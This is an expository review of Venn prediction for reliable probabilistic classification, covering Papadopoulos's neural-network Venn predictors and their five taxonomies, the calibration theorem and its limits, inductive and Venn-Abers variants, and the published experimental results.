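# Harris Papadopoulos on Venn prediction with neural networks

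## What does a Venn predictor promise about its probabilities?

Harris Papadopoulos is a computer scientist at Frederick University in Cyprus and earned a doctorate in machine learning from Royal Holloway, University of London, in 2004, according to Frederick University's *Academic Personnel Short Profile / Short CV*. Most machine learning methods do not indicate how likely each prediction is to be correct, which is a serious problem in risky settings such as medical diagnosis. He addressed this problem in *Reliable Probabilistic Classification with Neural Networks* (2013).

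Papadopoulos combined neural networks with Venn prediction, a method that attaches a range of probabilities to each possible answer. The range comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds for a Venn predictor built on any learning method, or on none, so the guarantee is easiest to understand without neural networks.

The guarantee concerns calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out true. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. A good forecast must also be informative, with probabilities that vary from case to case and come close to 0 or 1 where the evidence allows.

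The guarantee assumes only that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. For a hospital, this means that past and future patients come from the same population and that one patient's illness doesn't affect the next one's. The distribution can take any form. But if the hospital starts to admit a different kind of patient, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

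A *class* is a true label, such as "ill" or "healthy". A *taxonomy* is a rule for sorting examples into groups, called *categories*. Classes and categories are easy to confuse because one simple taxonomy groups examples by the label a classifier gives them. Since the classifier makes mistakes, the category "labelled ill by the classifier" contains some healthy patients. The share of patients in that category who are truly ill is the kind of number a Venn predictor uses as a probability.

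### The procedure

Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov introduced Venn prediction in *Self-calibrating Probability Forecasting* (2004). Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer treated it at length in their book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), and the second edition (2022) covers it in the chapter *Probabilistic Classification*. The method is named after the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who analysed the problem of choosing which earlier cases to count when finding the probability of something in a new case. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

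The ordinary approach is to pick earlier cases that resemble the new one and take the share of them that were positive. A Venn predictor does almost the same, except that the new example joins the count. Its label is unknown, so the predictor tries every possibility:

1. Give the new example one of the possible labels.
2. Sort all the examples, the new one included, into categories.
3. In the category that contains the new example, work out the share of each label.
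4. Go back and do the same with the next possible label.

In symbols, if $T$ is the new example's category when its trial label is $y$, the probability of class $j$ is

$$p^{y}(j) = \frac{\text{number of examples in } T \text{ with label } j}{\text{number of examples in } T}.$$

Suppose the new example is in a category with nine others, seven of them positive. Seven of the ten members are positive if the new example gets the trial label "negative", and eight are if it gets "positive". The predictor therefore outputs a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 that the new example is positive.

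With more than two classes the arithmetic is the same. Take a category whose nine other members comprise five examples of class A, three of B and one of C:

| Trial label | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| B | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |
| C | 5/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |

Each row is a probability distribution, and the set of rows is the *multiprobability prediction*. The lowest and highest values in a column give the *probability interval* for that class, here 0.5 to 0.6 for A. When Papadopoulos needs a single number, he averages the column. This *mean probability* is about 0.53 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.13 for C, and his predictor picks the class with the highest mean.

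Every interval in the table is exactly 0.1 wide. This is because, when the category has the same $m$ members under every trial label, only the new example's own label changes. A class with $k$ examples among the other members gets probability $(k+1)/m$ when it is the trial label and $k/m$ otherwise, so its interval is $1/m$ wide.

The trial label often changes which examples share a category with the new one. This is because many taxonomies, including those based on Papadopoulos's neural networks, depend on a model trained on all the examples, including the new one with its trial label. If "negative" puts the new example with nine others, seven of them positive, and "positive" puts it with nineteen others, eighteen of them positive, the two probabilities of a positive label are 7/10 and 19/20. The interval from 0.7 to 0.95 then reflects how much the sorting into categories depends on one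 label.

### The theorem and its proof

Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, gave the guarantee its simplest form, for two classes coded 0 and 1. They call a probability $P$ perfectly calibrated for a label $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}(Y \mid P) = P,$$

so that among all the occasions on which $P$ takes the value 0.7, the label is 1 in exactly 70%. Their theorem is that, for i.i.d. examples, the probability computed with the *true* label of the new example is perfectly calibrated. In the case of the ten examples, that means 8/10 if the new example is in fact positive and 7/10 if it is in fact negative.

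To prove this, we put the training examples and the new one, with its true label, into a bag and forget their order. Because the examples are i.i.d., every order is equally likely, so the new example is equally likely to be any of those in the bag. The taxonomy then divides the bag into categories. If the new example belongs to a category with $m$ members, $k$ of them positive, it is equally likely to be any of those $m$, so its chance of being positive is $k/m$. The predictor computes this same $k/m$ when it tries the true label. Pooling categories with the same share of positives leaves that share unchanged, and the result still holds after averaging over all possible bags.

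The step from the bag to the categories works only if the taxonomy ignores the order of the examples. Otherwise, the taxonomy could single out the new example, which always comes last. It could, for instance, put the last example in the same category as all the positive ones. With 50 positive and 50 negative training examples, the two trial labels would then give positive fractions of 50/51 and 51/51. The predictor would therefore give every new example at least a 98% probability of being positive, even though half the population is negative.

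Ignoring order is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. Vovk and Petej describe an order-dependent predictor that in effect discards the first training example and counts the rest, and it is still calibrated. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the only methods that ignore order and have this kind of calibration are Venn predictors and Venn predictors with superfluous probabilities added.

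A Venn predictor outputs several probabilities because, as Vovk and colleagues point out, no method that outputs only one can be calibrated automatically. For example, a forecaster who sees a coin land heads once and reports the observed frequency gives heads a probability of 1, which is wrong for any coin that can land tails. The Venn predictor's guarantee is limited, since the 2022 edition of the book counts the whole prediction as valid whenever any one of its components is.

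### Valid and useless

The proof doesn't require the taxonomy to be sensible. The theorem still holds if the taxonomy sorts patients by the last digit of their phone number.

Two extreme taxonomies show that a Venn predictor can be valid but uninformative. The first puts every example in a single category. With thousands of examples its intervals are extremely narrow, but every patient gets the same one, close to the overall share of ill patients. The second sorts examples by their own labels, which the rules permit. Trying "positive" for a new patient then gives a probability of 1, and trying "negative" gives 0. Every patient therefore gets the interval from 0 to 1, which is certain to contain a calibrated probability because one of its ends matches the patient's true label.

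A useful taxonomy lies somewhere between. Its categories should be large enough for the frequencies to be stable and homogeneous enough for them to be relevant to the new case, but enlarging a category tends to make it less homogeneous. Vovk and colleagues stress an advantage of the method: sorting too finely produces visibly wide intervals, whereas an ordinary classifier that has overfitted (learned the accidents of its training data) may give no sign of it. They also proved that a Venn predictor exists whose probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate, whatever the source of the examples. This result leaves open which taxonomy to choose when there are only a few hundred patients.

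### Two coins

A Venn predictor's interval is not guaranteed to contain the true probability, though it is easy to misread it that way. In *ExCAPE WP1. Probabilistic prediction*, Toccaceli, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) suggest informally that one can assume it does, but they also state that nobody knows which of the two probabilities is the calibrated one. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) goes further and describes the interval of a Venn-Abers predictor, a common type of Venn predictor, as guaranteed to contain the true probability for i.i.d. data.

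The interval between a Venn predictor's two probabilities may not contain the true probability. If a coin lands heads in 58 of 100 flips, a Venn predictor with a single category gives 58/101 and 59/101 as the probabilities of heads on the next flip, so the interval is [0.574, 0.584]. But 100 flips are too few to estimate the coin's bias to within a hundredth. The standard error of the observed frequency, the typical size of its chance deviation from the truth, is about 0.05, five times the width of the interval. The coin could easily be fair. With a fair coin and 100 flips, the interval contains 0.5 only if exactly 50 flips are heads, which happens about 8% of the time.

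Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) made this argument in general form in *Distribution-free binary classification*. With $n$ examples in a single category, the Venn interval has a width of order $1/n$, while the error in estimating a probability is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the interval shrinks faster than the error as data are added. At 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the standard error is about fifty times the width. Gupta and colleagues had hoped to prove that the middle of the interval is calibrated to within half its width. They could not, and they offered the coin-like case as evidence that no such result holds in general. A confidence interval that covers the true probability in, say, 95% of repetitions has to be far wider. For the same 100 flips, a method in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) that also assumes nothing about the coin's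 bias gives roughly 0.44 to 0.72.

The probability 0.584 can be "perfectly calibrated" for a coin that may be fair because calibration here is relative to the bag, which fixes the number of heads in all 101 flips. If the next flip is heads, that number is 59 and the calibrated probability is 59/101. Among all runs of 101 flips with 59 heads, the last flip is heads in 59 out of 101, even for a fair coin. But the forecaster has seen only the first 100 flips and can't tell whether the run belongs to this group without knowing the last one. Given those flips, a fair coin's chance of heads is still a half. Gupta and colleagues therefore regard the theorem mainly as theoretical guidance, since it does not tell a user which number to report.

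The theorem also applies only to a class chosen in advance, such as heads, but Papadopoulos's predictor first picks the class with the highest mean probability and then gives that class's interval as "the probability interval of it being correct". Picking the highest estimate favours classes whose estimates are too high by chance.

The following case is a fresh calculation, with no counterpart in the literature cited here. Flip a fair coin three times and bet that the fourth flip will match the majority. The bet loses half the time, whatever the first three flips were. With a single category, three identical flips (probability 1/4) give an error interval of [0, 0.25], and a two-to-one split (probability 3/4) gives [0.25, 0.5]. The upper bound on the error averages

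$$\tfrac14 \times 0.25 + \tfrac34 \times 0.5 = 0.4375,$$

which is below the true error rate of 0.5. The bag shows what goes wrong. If the four flips comprise two heads and two tails, then whichever flip comes last, the other three have a majority of the opposite face. The bet loses every time, although half the flips in the bag are heads.

The gap shrinks with more data. After 101 flips the upper bound averages about 0.465, and after 1,001 about 0.488. The gap also matters less when one class is much more probable than the others, because chance then seldom determines which class ranks first. In the first experiment with the method, on 9,298 handwritten digits, Vovk and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.25% against an average error interval of 4.07% to 4.19%. The error rate is slightly above the upper bound, but the excess is much smaller than chance alone could produce in a sample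 of that size. So the problem is probably negligible for a large dataset with an accurate classifier, but it is harder to dismiss for small medical datasets, where Venn prediction is most attractive.

### What is left of the guarantee

Defenders of the method can reply that the guarantee, though modest, holds exactly for any number of examples and requires no model of how the data arose. Ordinary methods of correcting a classifier's probabilities either assume that the correction has a particular mathematical form or become calibrated only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

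A stronger promise is hard to make. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the attributes vary continuously, so that no two examples are identical, any method whose 95% intervals cover the true probability for every possible source must also cover the label itself at least 95% of the time. The label is 0 or 1, so if every true probability is 0.5, the interval must usually contain both 0.5 and either 0 or 1, which makes it at least 0.5 wide. A promise about each individual's true probability is therefore either uninformative in such cases or dependent on further assumptions. Venn prediction avoids this problem by promising less. The most sensible reading of its promise seems to be that of Petej and Vovk (2026), who in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* treat the interval as approximately calibrated if it is narrow enough. This is an interpretation of their theorem, and the coin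 example shows its limit, since a narrow interval from a small category can still be far off.

Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, extended the guarantee beyond classification. They start with a fixed model and any procedure that adjusts its predictions to be perfectly calibrated on the data used for the adjustment, such as replacing predictions with the average outcome in each category. They then add the new example with each possible outcome in turn, redo the adjustment each time, and collect the resulting predictions in a set. The set contains a perfectly calibrated prediction for a wide range of loss functions (measures of how bad an error is), so the same proof covers predictions of averages, such as an expected cost, and quantiles, such as the level that 90% of costs stay below. The guarantee requires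 only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely, which is slightly weaker than i.i.d.

Van der Laan and Alaa also addressed a weakness in the original theorem. It guarantees calibration only on average over fresh training sets as well as fresh test cases, so it doesn't protect someone who trains once on an unlucky sample and then makes a thousand predictions. For example, if a fair coin lands heads 58 times in 100 flips, a forecaster who never updates will keep giving about 58% to an event that happens half the time. They proved that with i.i.d. data and a limited number of categories, *every* prediction in the set becomes calibrated for the particular training data as those data grow. The squared calibration error falls roughly in proportion to the number of categories divided by the number of examples. This removes the need to know the true label, but only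 for large samples.

A further version of their method aims at calibration within subgroups of the population. In tests with outcomes rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average width of the set was 0.0086 on a dataset with 4,354 examples and 18 attributes, and 0.665 on one with 797 examples and 101 attributes. On the smaller dataset, the member of the set computed with the true outcome had a calibration error of 0.0055, about a quarter of the 0.0209 for an ordinary single-valued correction. But a forecaster can't identify that member before the outcome is known, and a range covering two thirds of the scale is little help in finding it.

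## How did Papadopoulos turn a neural network into a Venn predictor?

A neural network classifier outputs numbers that look like probabilities, so an obvious taxonomy groups examples with similar outputs. Papadopoulos did this in 2011 for two-class networks, which have a single output between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that an example is positive. He divided this range into equal regions and made each region a category. The early studies used six regions, according to *Vesicoureteral Reflux Detection with Reliable Probabilistic Outputs* (Papadopoulos and Anastassopoulos, 2023).

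With six regions, an example with an output of 0.62 falls in the region from 0.5 to 0.67. The Venn predictor replaces 0.62 with the share of positive examples in that region, calculated once for each trial label. If 55% of the region's examples are positive, the reported probabilities will be close to 0.55. The network's own probabilities can therefore be wrong, as long as it sorts the examples well.

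Dividing each output into equal regions doesn't work when there are many classes. The Ecoli dataset in the 2013 paper has 336 proteins in eight classes, so the network has eight outputs. Cutting each output into six regions gives about 1.7 million combinations. Most of these are impossible because the outputs must add up to 1, but more than a thousand remain. That is far too many for 336 proteins, so the 2013 version needed coarser taxonomies.

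### The algorithm for several classes

Papadopoulos used small networks with one hidden layer of 5 to 11 units, depending on the dataset. Their output layer applies the softmax function, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each class. Training minimised the cross-entropy error, which is large when the output for an example's true class is small. The algorithm follows the general Venn procedure, with the network doing the sorting. For each trial label, it works as follows:

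1. Train the network on the training examples plus the new one with its trial label.
2. Run every example, the new one included, through the trained network.
3. Sort the examples into categories according to their outputs.

The predictor then counts labels, picks a class and reports an interval in the usual way.

Here is an invented example with three classes, "low", "medium" and "high", and a taxonomy that groups examples by the class with the highest output:

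| Trial label | Highest output | Probability of low | Probability of medium | Probability of high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 11/20 | 6/20 | 3/20 |
| Medium | Medium | 10/25 | 12/25 | 3/25 |
| High | Low | 10/20 | 6/20 | 4/20 |

Training with the label "medium" moved the new example into a different category. The mean probabilities are about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, so the prediction is "low", with a probability interval from 0.40 to 0.55.

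Retraining the network for each trial label puts the new example on the same footing as the old ones. A network usually fits the examples it trained on better than fresh ones, so if it had trained only on the old examples, the share of correct labels in each category would be too high for a new case. The general framework also allows all the examples to be treated alike by computing each one's output with a network trained on all the others, but this would need a separate network for every example as well as for every trial label.

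### The five taxonomies

Papadopoulos compared five rules for sorting the outputs, which he called V1 to V5. V1 works with any classifier, and he designed the other four for neural networks. With $c$ classes, they are:

| Taxonomy | Two examples share a category if | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | the same class has the highest output | $c$ |
| V2 | V1 holds and their highest outputs are on the same side of 0.75 | $2c$ |
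| V3 | V1 holds and their second-highest outputs are on the same side of 0.25 | $2c$ |
| V4 | V1 holds and the gaps between their two highest outputs are on the same side of 0.5 | $2c$ |
| V5 | the same set of classes has outputs above 0.25 | up to $2^c$ |

V2 to V4 each split every V1 category into confident and uncertain examples, but measure confidence differently. V5 treats every class with an output above 0.25 as plausible and groups examples with the same plausible classes.

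Suppose the network gives one example the outputs (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for classes A, B and C, and another (0.70, 0.15, 0.15):

| Taxonomy | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | Same category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | A | A | yes |
| V2 | A, highest output below 0.75 | A, highest output below 0.75 | yes |
| V3 | A, second output above 0.25 | A, second output below 0.25 | no |
| V4 | A, gap of 0.30 | A, gap of 0.55 | no |
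| V5 | A and B | A only | no |

Only one of the two examples has a clear rival to A. V2 does not capture this difference because it does not account for how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

V5 is the only one of the five taxonomies that considers which class has the second-highest output. For classes A, B and C, it separates outputs of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) from (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), while the other four put them in the same category. But it ignores which of the top two classes has the higher output, so (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) share a category. If most examples in that category belong to B, the Venn predictor will tend to predict B even when the network's highest output is for A.

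With only two classes, most of these differences disappear. If the highest output is $p$, the other is $1-p$ and the gap is $2p-1$. The three conditions for confidence are then

$$p > 0.75, \qquad 1-p < 0.25, \qquad 2p-1 > 0.5,$$

which are all the same condition. V2, V3 and V4 therefore coincide, and they amount to the 2011 method with four equal regions instead of six. V1 amounts to two regions. V5 has three categories, because it merges the two uncertain ones (leaning towards A and leaning towards B) into a single category running from 0.25 to 0.75.

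Papadopoulos used the same round-number thresholds for all his datasets. He argued that the finer taxonomies should give more accurate probabilities because the examples within each category are more alike. But finer categories may also contain too few examples. His on-line test on Ecoli started with 50 examples, and V2, V3 and V4 each have 16 categories for eight classes, so the categories started with an average of about three examples each.

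### Does the network ignore the order of the examples?

The calibration guarantee requires a taxonomy that treats the new example like all the others. Random starting weights meet this requirement because they don't depend on which example is new. It is less clear whether early stopping does. To prevent overfitting, Papadopoulos set aside 30% of the training set as a validation set and used the error on it to decide when to stop training. He also trained each network three times from different random weights and kept the one that did best on the validation set. Papadopoulos doesn't specify whether the new example could fall in the validation set.

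If he drew the 30% at random from the extended set, the new example was as likely as any other to be included, and the guarantee holds. If he always put the new example in the part used to fit the weights, the guarantee could fail.

An extreme case shows why. Take 100 examples, including the new one, half of class A and half of class B. Suppose the network memorises the 70 examples used for fitting and labels them all correctly, but gets only 60% of the 30 validation examples right. Under V1, category A then contains 35 fitted examples, all truly A, and 15 validation examples, of which 9 are truly A. The share of A in this category is 44/50, or 0.88.

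- If the new example is in the validation set 30% of the time, a new example in category A is truly A with probability $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.88$, as stated.
- If it is always among the fitted examples, the frequency is 100%, and the stated 0.88 is too low.
- If it is always in the validation set, the frequency is 60%, and the stated 0.88 is much too high.

These are the probabilities computed with the true label, which the theorem guarantees to be calibrated. Real networks with early stopping memorise far less than this, so any error was probably much smaller. The harmless reading is also the most likely one, because the paper describes the validation set as a share of "the corresponding training set", which for the Venn predictor includes the new example. Papadopoulos and Anastassopoulos later used a 20% validation set and did not clarify this point either.

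A similar problem could affect users who follow Papadopoulos's suggestion to choose the taxonomy and threshold by experimenting on the training examples, because a choice based only on those examples doesn't treat the new example like the others. Making the choice on separate data would be safer.

### The cost of retraining

The method is slow because it trains a new network for every trial label of every new example. The vehicle dataset in the 2013 paper has 846 examples and four classes. With three restarts for each label, a single prediction takes 12 training runs. The on-line test started with 50 examples and predicted the other 796, which makes 9,552 runs. An ordinary network retrained after every example, also with three restarts, would need 2,388.

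The difference is much larger in a batch test, where an ordinary network trains once and then predicts the whole test set. Papadopoulos split the vehicle data ten times, with about 85 test examples each time. The ordinary network needs 30 training runs for this, and the Venn predictor needs about 10,200. He called this inefficiency an important drawback and proposed an inductive version as the next step.

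### Training once

*Reliable Probability Estimates Based on Support Vector Machines for Large Multiclass Datasets* (Lambrou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2012) presented an early inductive Venn predictor. *Inductive Venn Prediction* (Lambrou, Nouretdinov and Papadopoulos, 2014) compared the approach in detail with the original transductive version.

The inductive method splits the labelled examples into two parts and trains the classifier once, on the larger part. It then runs the trained classifier on the rest, called the calibration set, and the taxonomy sorts those examples into categories. A new example joins the category that matches its classifier outputs. The predictor tries each possible label for the new example, as before, and counts the labels in that category. New examples require no retraining, so three training runs would be enough for a whole test set on the vehicle data.

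This also explains why early stopping doesn't invalidate the proof. The classifier is fixed before it is applied to the calibration examples or the new one, so it treats them all alike, however it was trained. The proof requires only that the calibration examples and the new example be interchangeable.

The new example's category has the same $m$ members whatever label the example gets, so the interval is always $1/m$ wide. Transductive intervals tend to be wider because retraining can move examples between categories.

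Antonis Lambrou's doctoral thesis, *Reliable Confidence Measures and Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Outputs in Classification Algorithms* (Lamprou, 2016), reports running times for the transductive and inductive methods. It mostly used support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. On 1,728 car evaluations, the on-line test took 53 minutes with the transductive method and under 4 minutes with the inductive one, which retrained only once every 20 examples. Cross-validation on 4,601 emails, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn, took more than 72 hours with the transductive method and less than five with the inductive one. A dataset of 130,065 particle measurements was too large for the transductive method.

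The cross-validation results also show what happened to the intervals. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better:

| Dataset and examples used | Method | Accuracy | Average interval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 100 | transductive | 84.9% | 72.1–94.9% | 0.224 |
| Cars, 100 | inductive | 81.1% | 80.3–89.0% | 0.281 |
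| Cars, 1,728 | transductive | 97.2% | 95.1–98.5% | 0.047 |
| Cars, 1,728 | inductive | 96.4% | 95.7–96.5% | 0.070 |
| Emails, 100 | transductive | 66.6% | 41.6–98.0% | 0.382 |
| Emails, 100 | inductive | 71.7% | 65.9–71.6% | 0.387 |
| Emails, 4,601 | transductive | 91.5% | 90.3–93.5% | 0.140 |
| Emails, 4,601 | inductive | 92.2% | 92.2–92.4% | 0.146 |

Lamprou seems too generous in counting the inductive method's narrower intervals as an advantage. The transductive method had the better Brier score in all 34 comparisons, 17 sample sizes on each of the two datasets. On the emails, the inductive method's accuracy fell outside its average interval at 13 of the 17 sample sizes, although never by more than 0.6 percentage points. One would expect this from the coin example. The inductive method's real advantage is speed, but it leaves fewer examples for training.

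### Letting the data set the thresholds

An inductive Venn predictor still needs a taxonomy, and the thresholds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 have no special justification. For two classes, the Venn-Abers predictors of Vovk and Petej avoid having to choose thresholds by using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the score rises.

Lamprou describes the usual algorithm, which sorts the examples by score and assigns 1 to each positive example and 0 to each negative one. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging until the values never decrease. The values then form a staircase. Each flat step acts as a category, and its height is the share of positive examples in it.

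A Venn-Abers predictor builds the staircase twice, once with the new example labelled negative and once with it labelled positive. Suppose that five calibration examples have these scores and labels:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A new example has a score of 0.5. If it is labelled 0, it merges with the examples at 0.3 and 0.4, and one of the three is positive, so the probability is 1/3. If it is labelled 1, it joins the examples at 0.6 and 0.8 in the top step, and all three are positive, so the probability is 1. The interval from 0.33 to 1 is very wide because there are only five calibration examples. With more data, the steps settle, and the labels determine their number and position, so nobody has to choose them.

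Ordinary isotonic regression builds the staircase without the new example and outputs a single number, with no such guarantee. In one of Lamprou's on-line tests on the car data, with a badly tuned support vector machine, isotonic regression gave probabilities near 100% when only about 70% of the predictions were correct. The inductive Venn predictor gave about 68%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the Venn predictor had a separate calibration set, while the isotonic regression used scores from the examples that had trained the classifier. This probably explains some of the difference.

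Venn-Abers predictors are no longer limited to classification. In *Inductive Venn-Abers Predictive Distributions*, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024) used them to predict a whole probability distribution for each numerical outcome.

### Deep networks

Retraining a deep network for every prediction would be impractical, so the inductive version is the natural choice. *Reliable Probability Intervals For Classification Using Inductive Venn Predictors* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) applied it to images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, images of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetable, and network traffic from a thermostat under ten kinds of cyberattack. The baselines were V1 to V4 with Papadopoulos's thresholds.

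They left out V5 because $2^c$ categories would be infeasible with so many classes, but this overstates the difficulty. At most three outputs can exceed 0.25, since four would add up to more than 1, so 43 classes allow about 13,000 categories rather than $2^{43}$. A program also only has to store the categories that contain examples. A better reason to leave out V5 is that many of the categories would be nearly empty.

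Their own taxonomies use distances instead of output probabilities. They trained a siamese network, which learns from pairs of examples to place members of the same class close together and members of different classes far apart. One taxonomy groups examples by the majority class among their nearest neighbours in the training data, and a finer version also counts how many neighbours disagree. Another groups examples by the nearest class centre, and its finer version also uses the distance to that centre.

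Accuracy on traffic signs was 99.6% to 99.8% with the distance-based taxonomies, compared with 99.1% to 99.4% with V1 to V4. On the thermostat data, the nearest-neighbour taxonomies reached 93.5%, compared with 83.0% for the best baseline, but the class-centre ones reached only 79.4%. Since the two groups of taxonomies used differently trained networks, the gains may come as much from the networks as from the taxonomies. Every method took less than 7 milliseconds per prediction, which is fast enough for real-time use.

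On the traffic signs, the finer baseline taxonomies (V2, V3 and V4) double the number of categories from 43 to 86. When Boursinos and Koutsoukos grouped predictions by their stated probability, each of these taxonomies had at least one group in which the probability and the observed accuracy differed by 0.58 or more. The largest gap for V1 was 0.005. A group with very few predictions can produce a large gap by chance, so this doesn't prove that the finer taxonomies were worse overall.

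The interval widths that Boursinos and Koutsoukos report can't be right as they stand. They give an average width of about 0.0000033 for V1 on traffic signs. An inductive interval is $1/m$ wide, so that average would require categories of about 300,000 examples, but the whole dataset has only about 50,000 images.

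## Were the probabilities more reliable than the network's own?

Papadopoulos tested the five Venn predictors on four datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare learning methods:

| Dataset | Examples | Classes | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | 151 | 3 | predict whether an assistant's evaluation is low, medium or high |
| Glass | 214 | 6 | identify a type of glass from its chemical composition |
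| Ecoli | 336 | 8 | predict where in the cell a protein ends up |
| Vehicles | 846 | 4 | recognise a type of vehicle from its silhouette |

The classes in the glass and Ecoli data are very uneven in size. The Ecoli classes range from two proteins to 143. Papadopoulos chose the number of hidden units by testing the ordinary network on random splits of the same data, which, he notes, slightly favours the ordinary network.

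### The on-line test

The on-line test checks whether a predictor makes as many errors as its probabilities imply. For example, ten predictions that each have a probability of 0.8 should produce about two errors. The test starts with 50 labelled examples. The predictor then classifies new examples one at a time, and after each one it learns the true label and adds the example to the training data.

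A Venn predictor gives an interval from $L_i$ to $U_i$ for the class it picks for example $i$. After $n$ predictions, the number of errors should therefore lie, apart from chance variation, between

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-U_i) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-L_i).$$

For example, three predictions with intervals of 0.7 to 0.8, 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1 imply between 0.3 and 0.9 errors. Papadopoulos plotted these bounds with the cumulative error curve, which goes up by one at every mistake. The curve stayed between the bounds for all five taxonomies on all four datasets.

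An ordinary network gives one probability for its chosen class, so its expected errors form a single curve. On every dataset the network made more errors than its probabilities implied. Papadopoulos calculated how likely such a large gap would be if the network's probabilities were right. These p-values were 0.0087 for the teaching assistants, 0.00091 for glass, 0.026 for Ecoli and 0.000013 for vehicles.

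A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for overconfidence, which may be strong even if the overconfidence is modest. The p-values do limit how large the overconfidence could be, because the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome is at most 1/4. A calculation made for this report, using the normal approximation, suggests that the networks understated their error rates by at most 13 percentage points on the teaching assistant and glass data, 8 on the vehicle data and 7 on the Ecoli data. The vehicle data gave the smallest p-value partly because it had 796 predictions, compared with 101 for the teaching assistant data.

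This is good evidence that the ordinary networks were overconfident. The evidence that the Venn predictors were calibrated is weaker, since a wide interval makes the test easy to pass. In one of Lamprou's on-line tests, on 1,599 red wines, the average interval of the transductive Venn predictor ran from 19% to 89%. Its accuracy of 48% fell inside that interval, but almost any accuracy would have. Papadopoulos plotted his bounds without giving their average width. The theorem doesn't prove that the predictors were calibrated either, because it doesn't cover a class that the predictor picks after seeing the probabilities.

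A running total can also hide inaccurate probabilities when some are too high and others too low. Suppose a predictor gives 100 predictions a probability of 0.9 and another 100 a probability of 0.7, and 80 in each group are correct. The probabilities imply 10 + 30 = 40 errors, which matches the actual total of 20 + 20 = 40, even though every probability is off by 0.1.

Other averages can mislead in a similar way. In *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers*, Johansson, Löfström and Sönströd (2023) predicted machine failures from 10,000 records, of which 339 were failures. They measured the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies after grouping similar probabilities. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error of 0.007 over all records but 0.147 over those where it predicted a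 failure.

### The batch test

For the batch test, Papadopoulos trained on 90% of each dataset and tested on the other 10%. He repeated this with ten random splits and pooled the results. Each Venn predictor had to give a single number for each class, so he used its mean probability. He compared the methods on four measures:

- *Accuracy* is the share of correct predictions.
- *Cross-entropy* adds up $-\ln p$ over the test examples, where $p$ is the probability given to the true class. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are very expensive.
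- The *Brier score* is again the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, here summed over the classes. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first class is true, the example scores 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26.
- The *reliability score* is the part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration.

Lower is better for the last three. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest value among the five Venn predictors:

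| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | network | 45.3% | 155.6 | 0.632 | 0.0475 |
| | Venn | 47.3–52.7% | 150.6–156.3 | 0.600–0.629 | 0.0215–0.0335 |
| Glass | network | 57.6% | 236.4 | 0.570 | 0.0172 |
| | Venn | 58.6–60.5% | 213.2–217.7 | 0.525–0.535 | 0.0089–0.0124 |
| Ecoli | network | 86.8% | 151.3 | 0.209 | 0.0061 |
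| | Venn | 88.5–89.4% | 156.1–164.4 | 0.195–0.204 | 0.0059–0.0061 |
| Vehicles | network | 80.4% | 356.6 | 0.262 | 0.0139 |
| | Venn | 80.8–82.1% | 368.5–380.1 | 0.249–0.259 | 0.0086–0.0106 |

All five Venn predictors beat the network on accuracy and Brier score on every dataset, but the margins were small. The largest gain in accuracy was on the teaching assistant dataset, where V5 got 79 of 150 predictions right and the network got 68. Some of that gain may be due to chance, since the standard error is about 6 when about half of 150 predictions are correct, and V5 was the best of five taxonomies. The ten test sets also overlapped, so the 150 predictions covered only about 98 different examples. Both methods did poorly on this dataset. Giving each of the three classes a probability of 1/3 every time would produce a Brier score of 0.667, not much worse than either method's.

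Some of the improvement may come from averaging networks, which often improves predictions, rather than from Venn prediction itself. The mean probability averages the results of several networks, one for each trial label, while the ordinary classifier used a single network, the best of three. An average of several ordinary networks would have been a fairer comparison.

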